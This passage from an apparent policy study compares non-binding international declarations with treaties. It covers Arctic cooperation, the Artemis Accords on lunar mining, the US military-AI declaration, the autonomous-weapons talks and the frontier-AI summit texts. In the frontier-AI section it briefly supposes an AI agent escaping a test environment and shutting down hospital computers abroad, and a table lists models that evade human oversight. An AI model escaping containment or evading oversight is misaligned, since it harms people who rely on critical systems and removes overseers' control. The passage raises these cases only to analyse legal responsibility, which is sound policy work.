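| Treaty on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean | Yes | Annual meetings, with Russia taking part |
| Polar Code | Yes | IMO extended it in 2023 |
| Arctic science agreement of 2017 | Yes | Paused since March 2022 because Russia is a party |
| Arctic Council | No | No ministerial cooperation; working groups online since 2024 |

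The science agreement counts against both trusting treaties simply because they are binding and the case for informality. All eight Arctic states signed it to make it easier for researchers and their equipment to cross borders. Its binding form did not keep it running, and governments paused it almost as easily as they paused the Council. The arrangements that continued have members from outside the Arctic, or a body that can act without the eight states' agreement. Their members would also lose something by leaving. Russia wants international recognition of its seabed claim, and every coastal state has an interest in keeping foreign fleets away from the central Arctic Ocean.

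Mutual interest probably explains more of the restraint than the declaration does. Even before the war, *Ilulissat-initiativet 10 år efter* (Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen, 2018) attributed the prospects for continued cooperation partly to Russia's strong economic reasons for keeping the Arctic peaceful. The declaration may have made that interest easier to express, and Danish diplomats used its language for well over a decade. There is no clear case since 2022 of a government acting against its own interests because it had signed.

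A treaty among the five Arctic coastal states in 2008 could in principle have added a court, but three of them were very unlikely to accept one at Ilulissat. Canada and Russia had both opted out of compulsory rulings on sea boundary disputes under UNCLOS, and the United States had not joined the convention. When Trump made his threats over Greenland, the United States was already bound by the UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty. Another treaty would have given Denmark little more than an additional text to cite and perhaps a forum for its complaints.

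Lloyd Axworthy, who was Canada's foreign minister when the Arctic Council began, thinks the lack of a forum for complaints matters. In *Selective Sovereignty and Autocratic Aggression* (2025), he recalls that the Council's founders excluded security as part of a bargain in which the United States accepted Indigenous organisations as permanent participants. As a result, no Arctic forum can respond collectively when one member puts pressure on another's sovereignty. He proposes that Canada and the Nordic states create one, again with permanent Indigenous participants. Such a group could agree on a position quickly, but it would not include Russia and the United States, the two states whose conduct prompted the idea.

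## The Artemis Accords: a few spacefaring states interpret space law and invite others to sign

The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles for exploring and using the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. The United States and seven other countries signed them on 13 October 2020. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in late October 2026, according to NASA. The founding members presented much of their text as an application of existing law, as the Arctic Five had done at Ilulissat. But the law of the sea already determined who owned most of the Arctic seabed, whereas space law had never settled whether a company may keep what it mines on the Moon.

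### What the space treaties say about mining

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty grew out of a non-binding declaration. In December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space. *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, a collection by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), shows that negotiators carried much of it into the treaty three years later. Article II, which repeats one of the 1963 principles almost word for word, rules out national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon, by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means".

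Neither text mentions minerals. Those who think mining is lawful argue that Article II forbids taking territory and that Article I leaves space free for "use" by all states. They compare lunar ice to fish on the high seas, which belong to whoever catches them although nobody owns the water. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept the rocks they brought back from the Moon, and other states did not treat this as appropriation.

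Opponents point out that Article II also forbids appropriation by means of use. A company that empties a deposit of ice deprives everyone else of it permanently, which is hard to distinguish from taking the ground. A few hundred kilograms of rock collected for science are a weak precedent for a mining industry. Article I also requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. The argument for mining seems somewhat stronger on ownership, but it leaves unclear what the duty to benefit all countries would require of a mining company.

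The 1979 Moon Agreement calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to setting up an international regime for mining once it is about to become feasible. The regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration. The UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists only 17 parties, not including the United States, Russia or China.

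### How the United States prepared the Accords

In 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own resources they extract in space. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates later passed similar laws, and both became founding members of the Accords. In April 2020 President Trump signed an executive order rejecting the view that space is a global commons. He told the State Department to object if anyone treated the Moon Agreement as customary law, and to seek joint statements and arrangements with other governments on using space resources.

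NASA published an outline of the Accords the following month. By October the United States had agreed on the text with Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Australia was the only one of the eight that had joined the Moon Agreement.

NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) describes itself as "a political commitment" that is not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. It covers only the civil activities of government space agencies. However, parts of it can become binding indirectly. The signatories expect to arrange joint missions through separate agreements, which "should reference these Accords" and include provisions for implementing the Accords. A country that wants a role in an American lunar mission may therefore have to accept, in a binding contract or treaty, commitments that were only political when it signed the Accords.

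### What the text restates and what it adds

Several sections of the Accords mostly restate existing law. The signatories affirm that they will cooperate for peaceful purposes, help astronauts in distress and register their spacecraft. They also promise to use common technical standards and to preserve historic landing sites, which the Outer Space Treaty does not mention. They should mostly keep the promise on standards without being forced to, because a fuel connector is of little use if it doesn't fit anyone else's tank.

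The Accords differ most from the two treaties on mining and the control of sites.

| | Outer Space Treaty | Moon Agreement | Artemis Accords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of resources | Not mentioned | Nobody may own resources "in place" | Extraction is not inherently appropriation |
| Rules for mining | States must authorise and supervise their companies | Parties must create an international regime | No new regime; signatories will contribute to UN work |
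| Sharing of benefits | Use must benefit all countries | Equitable sharing among the parties | No sharing rule |
| Information | States report results as far as practicable | Parties also report resources they discover | Signatories report extraction and share scientific data |
| Working areas | Consultation before harmful interference | A station may use only the area it needs | Temporary safety zones |

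A safety zone is the area in which an operation, or an accident during it, could reasonably cause harmful interference. The operating state sets the zone's size on scientific and engineering grounds and informs the other signatories and the UN. Before working inside the zone, other signatories must notify the operator and coordinate with it. This gives the treaty's vague duty of "due regard" a practical meaning. Without an arrangement like this, one lander could easily spray another with dust.

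Critics worry that safety zones will in effect become property claims. The signatories promise to respect free access to all areas of the Moon and to end a zone when the operation ends. That is reassuring for a two-week mission, but a mine might operate for decades and keep its zone throughout. Near the Moon's south pole, only a few ridges get almost constant sunlight, and the first operator to reach one could in practice hold it without claiming to own it.

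The promise to share data also has a gap that favours mining companies, because it covers private operations only when a company is acting for a signatory. Under the Accords, a company that maps an ice deposit at its own expense can keep the map secret, although the Outer Space Treaty still requires its government to report on the activity.

### How the resource clause takes a side

In Section 10 the signatories first say that extraction should comply with the Outer Space Treaty, which no party to the treaty would dispute. They then "affirm" that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. Russia, a party to the treaty, would have disputed this even before the Accords were signed, although the word "affirm" makes it sound like settled law. In April 2020 Russia's space agency had compared Trump's order on space resources to colonialism.

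The clause doesn't specify who owns extracted material, but if extraction is not appropriation, a state can let its companies own what they extract, as the United States did in 2015, without breaking Article II. The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some mining is appropriation, but the signatories give no example. Critics could previously argue that mining was unlawful until states agreed on a regime, but under the clause they would have to show what is wrong with a particular mine.

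A government that signs the Accords merely to support the Outer Space Treaty also has to endorse this interpretation of it, since the Accords have no procedure for accepting only some sections. Some governments may not give the clause much thought. When NASA announced Vietnam's signature, it listed Vietnam's commitments as peaceful exploration, aid to those in need, access to data, non-interference and historic sites, but did not mention mining.

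The Accords' clause on space resources is less radical than some of its opponents suggest. Even the Moon Agreement forbids ownership only of resources "in place", which implies that someone may own them once removed. The larger disagreement is over who licenses the mining and who shares in the proceeds. The states that drafted the Accords gained more by leaving out rules on these questions than they did from the clause itself, because signatories can comply fully while sharing only information.

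### What later entrants signed and received

The Accords gained signatories slowly at first and then much faster. They had 50 in December 2024, 59 in October 2025 and 70 by July 2026, when Serbia and Mauritius joined. Ireland signed in May 2026, the last of the European Space Agency's 23 members to do so.

None of the later entrants changed the text of the Accords. Under Section 13, a state that wants to join submits its signature to the United States "for addition to this text", and the Accords have no amendment procedure. Later entrants to the Arctic fishing talks could change the terms because the coastal states needed their consent, whereas the United States can send astronauts to the Moon without the consent of countries such as Vietnam.

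Later entrants have some say in how the signatories apply the principles. The signatories promised to consult periodically, and according to NASA (2026) they settled on a way of working together in 2024 and have agreed on recommendations. In May 2026, representatives of 30 countries met NASA and the State Department for two days of technical talks. A state that helps write a recommendation on safety zones might well influence their size, but it would be working within a concept the eight founding members chose.

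Signing the Accords does not guarantee a country a role in Artemis, the American programme to return astronauts to the Moon. *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) notes that signatories may or may not take part, and that countries without space programmes are welcome to sign. Signing was not always necessary either, since German industry was building a crucial part of NASA's Orion spacecraft years before Germany signed in 2023. The Accords therefore work only partly as a club that reserves benefits for its members. Signing gives a government a better chance of cooperation, and often a ceremony that marks closer relations with the United States.

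Most signatories also give up little by making these promises, because they have no plans to mine the Moon or build anything there. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in a NASA statement that signatories would help shape the future, "not from the sidelines". A country that dislikes the resource clause may find this persuasive if it expects mining to go ahead anyway. Its choice would then resemble Mexico's in Gruber's account of North American free trade, although a country with no lunar plans would lose much less by staying out than Mexico would have.

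### The Moon Agreement's parties divide

Saudi Arabia joined the Accords in July 2022. Less than six months later, it gave notice of its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement, which took effect in January 2024. It was the first state to withdraw from any of the five UN space treaties, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, thought the decision was not entirely unexpected, given the country's interest in developing a space sector and its participation in the Accords. The timing suggests that joining the Accords and leaving the Moon Agreement were connected, but doesn't prove it.

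At least eleven of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties have also signed the Accords: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye and Uruguay. In June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* still listed Saudi Arabia as the only state to have withdrawn from it. Türkiye signed the Accords after that, on 31 August (NASA, 2026).

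The two commitments are compatible for now. A government can believe that extraction is not appropriation and still want an international regime to govern it. They will conflict if companies begin large-scale mining under national licences, because the Moon Agreement's parties are legally bound to set up the regime before then.

Under Article 18 of the Moon Agreement, one third of the parties (six) can request a conference to consider the resource regime, but a majority (nine) must agree. At most six parties are outside the Accords, so they could make the request but would need support from at least three Accords signatories. The United States never joined the Moon Agreement, but most of the states that could establish its resource regime have now endorsed the American interpretation of Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

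### Russia, China and the rival lunar station

Russia and China have not signed the Accords. In 2021 they agreed to build an International Lunar Research Station, which they want to be operating near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. Around a dozen other countries have joined the project, including Pakistan and Venezuela, which are parties to the Moon Agreement. Countries join through agreements with the Chinese or Russian side, and the two governments have not asked them to endorse a rival interpretation of space law.

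Russian officials complained in 2020 that the American lunar programme was too centred on the United States. China has a more practical reason not to sign the Accords. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. The Accords are open to "any State", but China could sign them and still be refused the cooperation that makes signing worthwhile.

Countries can join both groups, as Thailand, Senegal and Serbia did when they signed the Accords after joining the Chinese-led project. China also does not seem to oppose using lunar resources, since it plans to test making building material from lunar soil on its Chang'e 8 mission. But the Accords' procedures for safety zones were written for signatories. If American and Chinese crews want the same ridge near the south pole, the law binding both will be Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires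 consultation before potentially harmful activities but does not specify what happens if consultation fails.

### Do 78 signatures change what the treaty means?

Supporters of the Accords can argue that the number of signatures shows how states understand Article II. The resource clause is specific enough to carry some weight as a shared interpretation under the Vienna Convention. The signatories include the United States, Japan, India and every member of the European Space Agency, which together operate a large share of the world's spacecraft.

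But the Outer Space Treaty has nearly 120 parties, and only an agreement among all of them could settle what Article II means. Even if every signatory of the Accords were a party to the treaty, about 40 parties, including Russia and China, would not have signed the Accords.

If the other parties stay silent once mining begins, the interpretation could still become the common one. Objections from non-signatories prevent this only if they dispute that extraction is lawful, not if they only complain that the Accords are too American. A state that extracts lunar material itself will also find it hard to argue that extraction is always appropriation. The narrow claim in Section 10 may therefore win general acceptance in time. Safety zones are much less likely to do so, because Russia and China would have to accept limits that others had designed.

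### The UN talks in 2026

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has more than 100 members and decides by consensus. In 2021 its Legal Subcommittee set up a working group on space resources and gave it until 2027 to recommend principles, which the General Assembly could then adopt as a resolution. Even if the talks succeed, they will probably produce another non-binding text, though Russia and China will have helped to write it.

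The working group met again at the subcommittee's 2026 session, according to the United Nations transcript *Outer Space*. The timetable for the committee's June session, in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026), lists three 55-minute lunchtime meetings for a separate team on consultation about lunar activities.

The committee was struggling with much simpler questions that year. In February the United States rejected the term "developing countries" and proposed "countries in special situations" instead. Delegates tried several compromises in June, but China and others wanted to keep the original term, and Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on space policy, reports that none won consensus. If the committee cannot agree on what to call these countries, it will have trouble agreeing on their share of the benefits from mining, for which the Moon Agreement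 promises them special consideration.

The signatories of the Accords promised to contribute their experience to these talks, and they share a position on extraction. They cannot impose it, because any member can block consensus. But delay does them little harm. A government that considers mining lawful can license it while the talks continue, because the Moon has no interim ban like the one that protects fish in the central Arctic Ocean.

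## The Political Declaration on military AI and the talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

In February 2023 the United States wrote a non-binding text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and invited other governments to endorse it, much as it had done for the Moon. Most states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The United States preferred statements on how existing law applies. By the end of 2026 it had stopped work on the Declaration, and US and Russian opposition had kept the talks in Geneva from becoming treaty negotiations.

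### What the Declaration restates and what it adds

The Declaration relies on international humanitarian law, the rules on how states fight wars, which are found mainly in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their 1977 protocols. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These principles already bind every state as customary law, so the endorsing states are reaffirming existing duties when they write that military AI "must be in compliance with applicable international law".

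In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on each measure in the declaration's final text. Steene is a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, so the commentary is a better guide to what the United States meant than to the text's faults.

Only one of the ten measures is mainly about law. Under it, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use military AI lawfully. Even this was not new for many endorsers, because Article 36 of the first 1977 protocol already requires its parties to review new weapons. The United States never joined that protocol, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

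The other nine measures are mostly good management. Armed forces should adopt principles for AI, have senior officials oversee the systems with the gravest consequences, reduce unintended bias and take appropriate care. They should be able to audit how developers built a system and should train its users not to trust it too readily. Each system should have a well-defined use, undergo testing throughout its life and have safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate it. These measures apply to much more than weapons, and Steene and Jenks mention payroll software and programs that help choose whom to promote.

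Humanitarian law does not spell out most of these practices, so the Declaration adds to it. But outsiders can check almost none of the practices. The endorsing states "will" implement the measures, yet each measure describes only what states "should" do, often qualified by "appropriate". According to Steene and Jenks, only a state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit its systems. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but the Declaration sets no deadline or format.

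### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version had twelve measures, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. Eight months later, the United States had not announced any endorsers, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) in the American Journal of International Law. The revised version, which was weaker in several places, opened in November with 32 endorsers.

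| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Human judgment | Part of the "appropriate care" that personnel should take | Mentioned only as an aim of training |
| Principles for AI | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Deactivation | Design systems so that they can be switched off | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
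| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to them | No mention |
| Reporting | Commit publicly to the Declaration | Also release appropriate information on implementation |

The nuclear clause was the most serious loss. In February, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* had called it a "cardinal proposal". CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, later urged the United States to "push for consensus on the nuclear norms that were removed", which suggests that some governments had been unwilling to accept them. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024, but separately from the Declaration.

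The change on human judgment is odder, because the United States removed from the international text a standard that it still applied at home. The February wording echoed the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The founding member seems to have weakened its own text of the Political Declaration to attract others, and governments that waited until November got easier terms than were offered in February. At Ilulissat, a reluctant founding member weakened the text. States that joined the Artemis Accords late had no such influence over the terms.

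### Endorsers, meetings and the American retreat

Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined the Political Declaration by 13 November 2023, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Analysts thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. The U.S. State Department (2023) also listed Malawi and San Marino among the countries that had joined, though both had very little military AI to restrain.

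The number of endorsers then grew slowly. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives a count of 54 for March 2024, when the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries for a two-day meeting. The endorsers planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. In October 2024 the US deputy defense secretary put the number of endorsers at close to 60, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That seems to be the last count an American official gave.

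The process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That October the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, warning of "a global governance regime". In January 2026 the administration published a military AI strategy that favors "hard-nosed realism" over "utopian idealism" and accepts "any lawful use" of AI. Without the practices it added, the Declaration would commit states to little more than lawful use.

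There seems to be no public example of a country changing how it develops or uses military AI because it endorsed the Declaration. Most of the examples Steene and Jenks give of the measures in practice are American policies that predate the Declaration. The Pentagon's directive already required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The measure on bias follows principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and closely resembles one of NATO's. The United States and its NATO allies could therefore comply by carrying on as before. The Declaration might have had more effect on countries with no such policies, but they had only about a year of meetings in which to learn from countries that did.

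### The military AI summits

The United States presented the Declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Governments have endorsed a separate non-binding text at each summit.

| Summit | Endorsing governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
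| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Eighty-five states attended the third summit, at A Coruña in Spain, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). About a third of them endorsed the text at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate. Others signed later. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, India, Israel or Russia. The organisers had not invited Russia to the first summit, and it did not attend the third.

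The Spanish text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, is more practical than the Declaration in some respects. It invites governments to keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents and name an official responsible for military AI. It has no clause on nuclear weapons. China refused to endorse the Seoul text mainly because of such a clause, according to Just Security, but leaving it out in Spain did not bring China back. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* notes more broadly that governments unsure of their relations with the great powers are reluctant to sign principles those powers might oppose.

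### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other dangers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The convention did gain a protocol in 2003, but it deals with explosives left behind after a war.

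In 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group agreed on guiding principles in 2019, but by 2023 it still had not agreed on a definition of these weapons. In May 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea proposed draft articles to clarify what existing humanitarian law requires. The group did not adopt them.

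From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that their chair kept revising. It combined a ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully with rules for the rest. On the last day of the group's final session, in September 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the US and Russia had put agreement in doubt. The experts did reach consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but didn't decide whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, called the result "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

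Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024, but these called for a report and consultations, not a treaty. In October 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The International Committee of the Red Cross described it as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though an instrument need not be binding. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules.

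The convention's parties met for a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Løvold reports that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but that the text then weakened. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still had the parties negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and they had all been removed by half past three.

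The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The expert group will also recommend whether it should be binding. The way to a binding instrument is "still open", as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said, but any party, including Russia and the United States, can block one.

### Did the Declaration block a treaty?

In 2023 an official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the Declaration "an attempt to radically undermine" work on a treaty. There is little evidence that it had this effect. The United States opposed a binding agreement before it wrote the Declaration and still opposed one after abandoning the Declaration's meetings. Russia, which made the last objections in November 2026, had never endorsed the Declaration.

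The text also has nothing like the Ilulissat sentence that there is "no need" for a new regime. Its endorsers promise to promote the measures elsewhere "without prejudice to ongoing discussions". Ireland, which endorsed the Declaration, and Austria, which chaired one of its working groups, were among the seven countries that proposed negotiations in 2026. The consensus rule explains the failure of the treaty talks much better than the Declaration does.

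The case for relying on declarations rests on the premises that existing law covers autonomous weapons, that it is clear enough how that law applies, that armed forces will follow the practices they declare, and that a treaty without the leading powers would do less than declarations would.

### Does existing law cover these weapons?

Almost everyone agrees that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The International Court of Justice wrote in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, accepts that the law covers autonomous weapons.

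Critics object that some weapons should not be built, even if existing law covers them. An autonomous weapon that accurately targeted only enemy soldiers might satisfy every existing rule, but the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would still ban it because they oppose letting machines target people. Humanitarian law also applies only in armed conflict, but the UN human rights office expects criminal organisations to get hold of such weapons.

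Defenders of existing law can reply that this moral argument for new law doesn't prove a gap in existing law, and that criminals already break the law when they kill people. An accurate machine might also spare civilians whom a frightened soldier would shoot. The reply is right about existing law, but, as with the Arctic, it doesn't follow that new law is unnecessary.

### Is it clear how the law applies?

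Suppose a commander launches a drone at noon, when the roads are empty, to search ten square kilometres for six hours and attack any tank it recognises. At four o'clock, the drone attacks a parked tank as a column of refugees passes it. Someone had to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, but the commander did so four hours earlier, and the drone may be unable to do it. The law does not specify how long such a judgment remains valid or how large an area it may cover. If refugees die, the commander can deny responsibility by saying he did not foresee their arrival, and the programmer by saying she did not order the attack.

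Defenders would answer that general rules always require judgment, and that militaries have long used weapons that wait for a target, such as sea mines. Taking precautions already means that a commander should not launch a weapon whose behavior they can't predict. This covers reckless launches, but it doesn't help a careful commander decide whether to let a weapon search for six minutes or six hours, and two governments could give different answers in good faith.

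The negotiations are evidence against the premise that existing law is clear. If it were, writing it down should be easy, and the United States proposed doing roughly that in 2023. Løvold reports that under one draft in November 2026, a new protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Even that approach did not survive the talks. A government that believed the law was clear but feared that negotiators would stretch it could have vetoed the result under the consensus rule.

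### Will armed forces do what they declare?

Armies have their own reasons to test weapons and train their operators, since a system that misidentifies targets may kill their own soldiers. The researcher Lauren Kahn, quoted in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, called the Declaration's measures "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to" and thought they could lead towards binding rules.

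Armies hardly need a declaration for practices they would follow anyway. It matters for practices that could put an army at a disadvantage, such as delaying a weapon for another review while a rival deploys its own, and those are the easiest to drop. The American government lost interest in the Declaration within two years of launching the final text.

Treaties can fail in this way too. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recently left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. But their parliaments voted on leaving, and each country had to give six months' notice. The United States could let the Declaration lapse without announcing it, and other governments cannot tell which endorsers still follow it.

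### Would a treaty without the leading powers do less?

After the November conference, Løvold argued that states would have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. Governments have previously negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions at separate conferences, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons through the General Assembly. Moving the talks removes the veto, but the states that would have used it usually stay out. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, and it has not eliminated any warheads.

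The Mine Ban Treaty is the best evidence that a treaty can change behavior without the leading military powers. China, Russia and the United States did not join, but most countries that had made anti-personnel mines stopped production, and legal trade in them almost disappeared. For several years even the United States limited its use of them to the Korean peninsula.

Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to restrain in this way. Inspectors can count mines, but autonomy may be only a software setting, so a drone that a pilot controls today could select its own targets after an update. Many armies also had little use for mines when they gave them up, whereas the war in Ukraine has made drones more valuable.

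A treaty without the leading powers would thus probably do less than a declaration those powers followed. But no such declaration exists now. The United States has stopped working on its own declaration, which China and Russia never endorsed. It is more realistic to compare a treaty with a text like Spain's, which none of the three countries signed. Unlike that text, a treaty would at least legally bind its parties. Its effect would depend partly on whether arms exporters such as South Korea and Türkiye, which both endorsed the Spanish text, accepted binding limits on what they sell.

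## Government declarations on frontier AI, from Bletchley to the US–China dialogue

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The law of war already applies to armies that use AI, but the governments at Bletchley had much less existing law to cite. No treaty governs when a company may release a dangerous model or who must pay for damage it causes abroad.

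### What law there is to reaffirm

Suppose an AI agent escapes a California company's test environment and shuts down hospital computers in Kenya. The International Law Commission set out the rules of state responsibility in 2001, and courts mostly treat them as customary law. Under these rules, a state is responsible for its own breaches of international law, but not normally for what private companies do. The company's conduct would count as the conduct of the United States only in special cases, for example if the company had acted on the government's instructions or the government had later adopted the conduct as its own.

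Kenya would do better to argue that the United States had failed in its own duty of due diligence. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The International Court of Justice held three years later that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania had to pay compensation, although the Court never established who had laid the mines. In later disputes about pollution, courts developed a broader duty to take reasonable steps to prevent significant harm across borders.

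The principle fits frontier AI reasonably well but leaves most of the practical questions open. It is unclear whether American officials must have known about this particular agent or only that such agents existed, and whether reasonable steps include inspecting models before release or only having a law against hacking. Some governments doubt that due diligence is a binding rule for harm done through computer networks, and in 2015 a group of UN experts listed it among voluntary norms. Territory is also a difficult question, because if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers someone needs to run it), the harm may start on a computer in a third country that had nothing to do with building the model.

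Human rights law has a similar gap. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each party to secure the rights of people within its territory and jurisdiction, and the committee that oversees the covenant reads this as including protection from companies. Kenya would therefore owe its patients protection from a developer it cannot regulate. Whether the United States owes them anything is disputed, since it has long denied that the covenant applies outside its territory. Under non-binding UN guiding principles from 2011, companies should respect human rights.

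UNCLOS set rules for which seabed each of the Arctic Five could claim, what evidence to submit and which body would examine it. A comparable treaty on frontier AI would have to specify which government is responsible for a model that a company trains in one country and runs in another, how dangerous a model must be before any duties begin, and who checks. Without such rules, a declaration that existing law applies to frontier AI is true but gives a government very little to act on.

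### The Council of Europe convention

The closest thing to a binding alternative is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Parties to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks to these, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Several countries outside Europe helped draft the convention. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed it, but China has not.

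The convention has large exemptions. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them, but for all other companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks in some other way. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. That exception might bring the escaped agent under the convention, but a developer could spend months training a dangerous model before the convention clearly applied.

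The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence will enter into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. None had done so by March 2026. Once in force, the convention would have no court of its own, only a conference where the parties report and consult. It would be legally binding, unlike the summit declarations, but it may require less on the most capable models than governments promised in Seoul.

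### Four summits and their texts

Governments have held four main AI summits since 2023, and issued a non-binding text at each.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | About 60 | More than 80 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
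| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Safety in general terms; risks to reliable information | "Secure and trusted AI" as one of seven pillars |
| Thresholds | None | Proposals due before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Follow-up | A network for safety research; another summit | Cooperation between safety institutes; a scientific report | Studies of AI's effects on energy and work | Voluntary measures by industry |

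The Bletchley signatories acknowledged the danger of frontier AI but committed to little. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, develop policies suited to those risks in their own countries, and support research. They also wrote that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which put the main burden on companies that hadn't signed.

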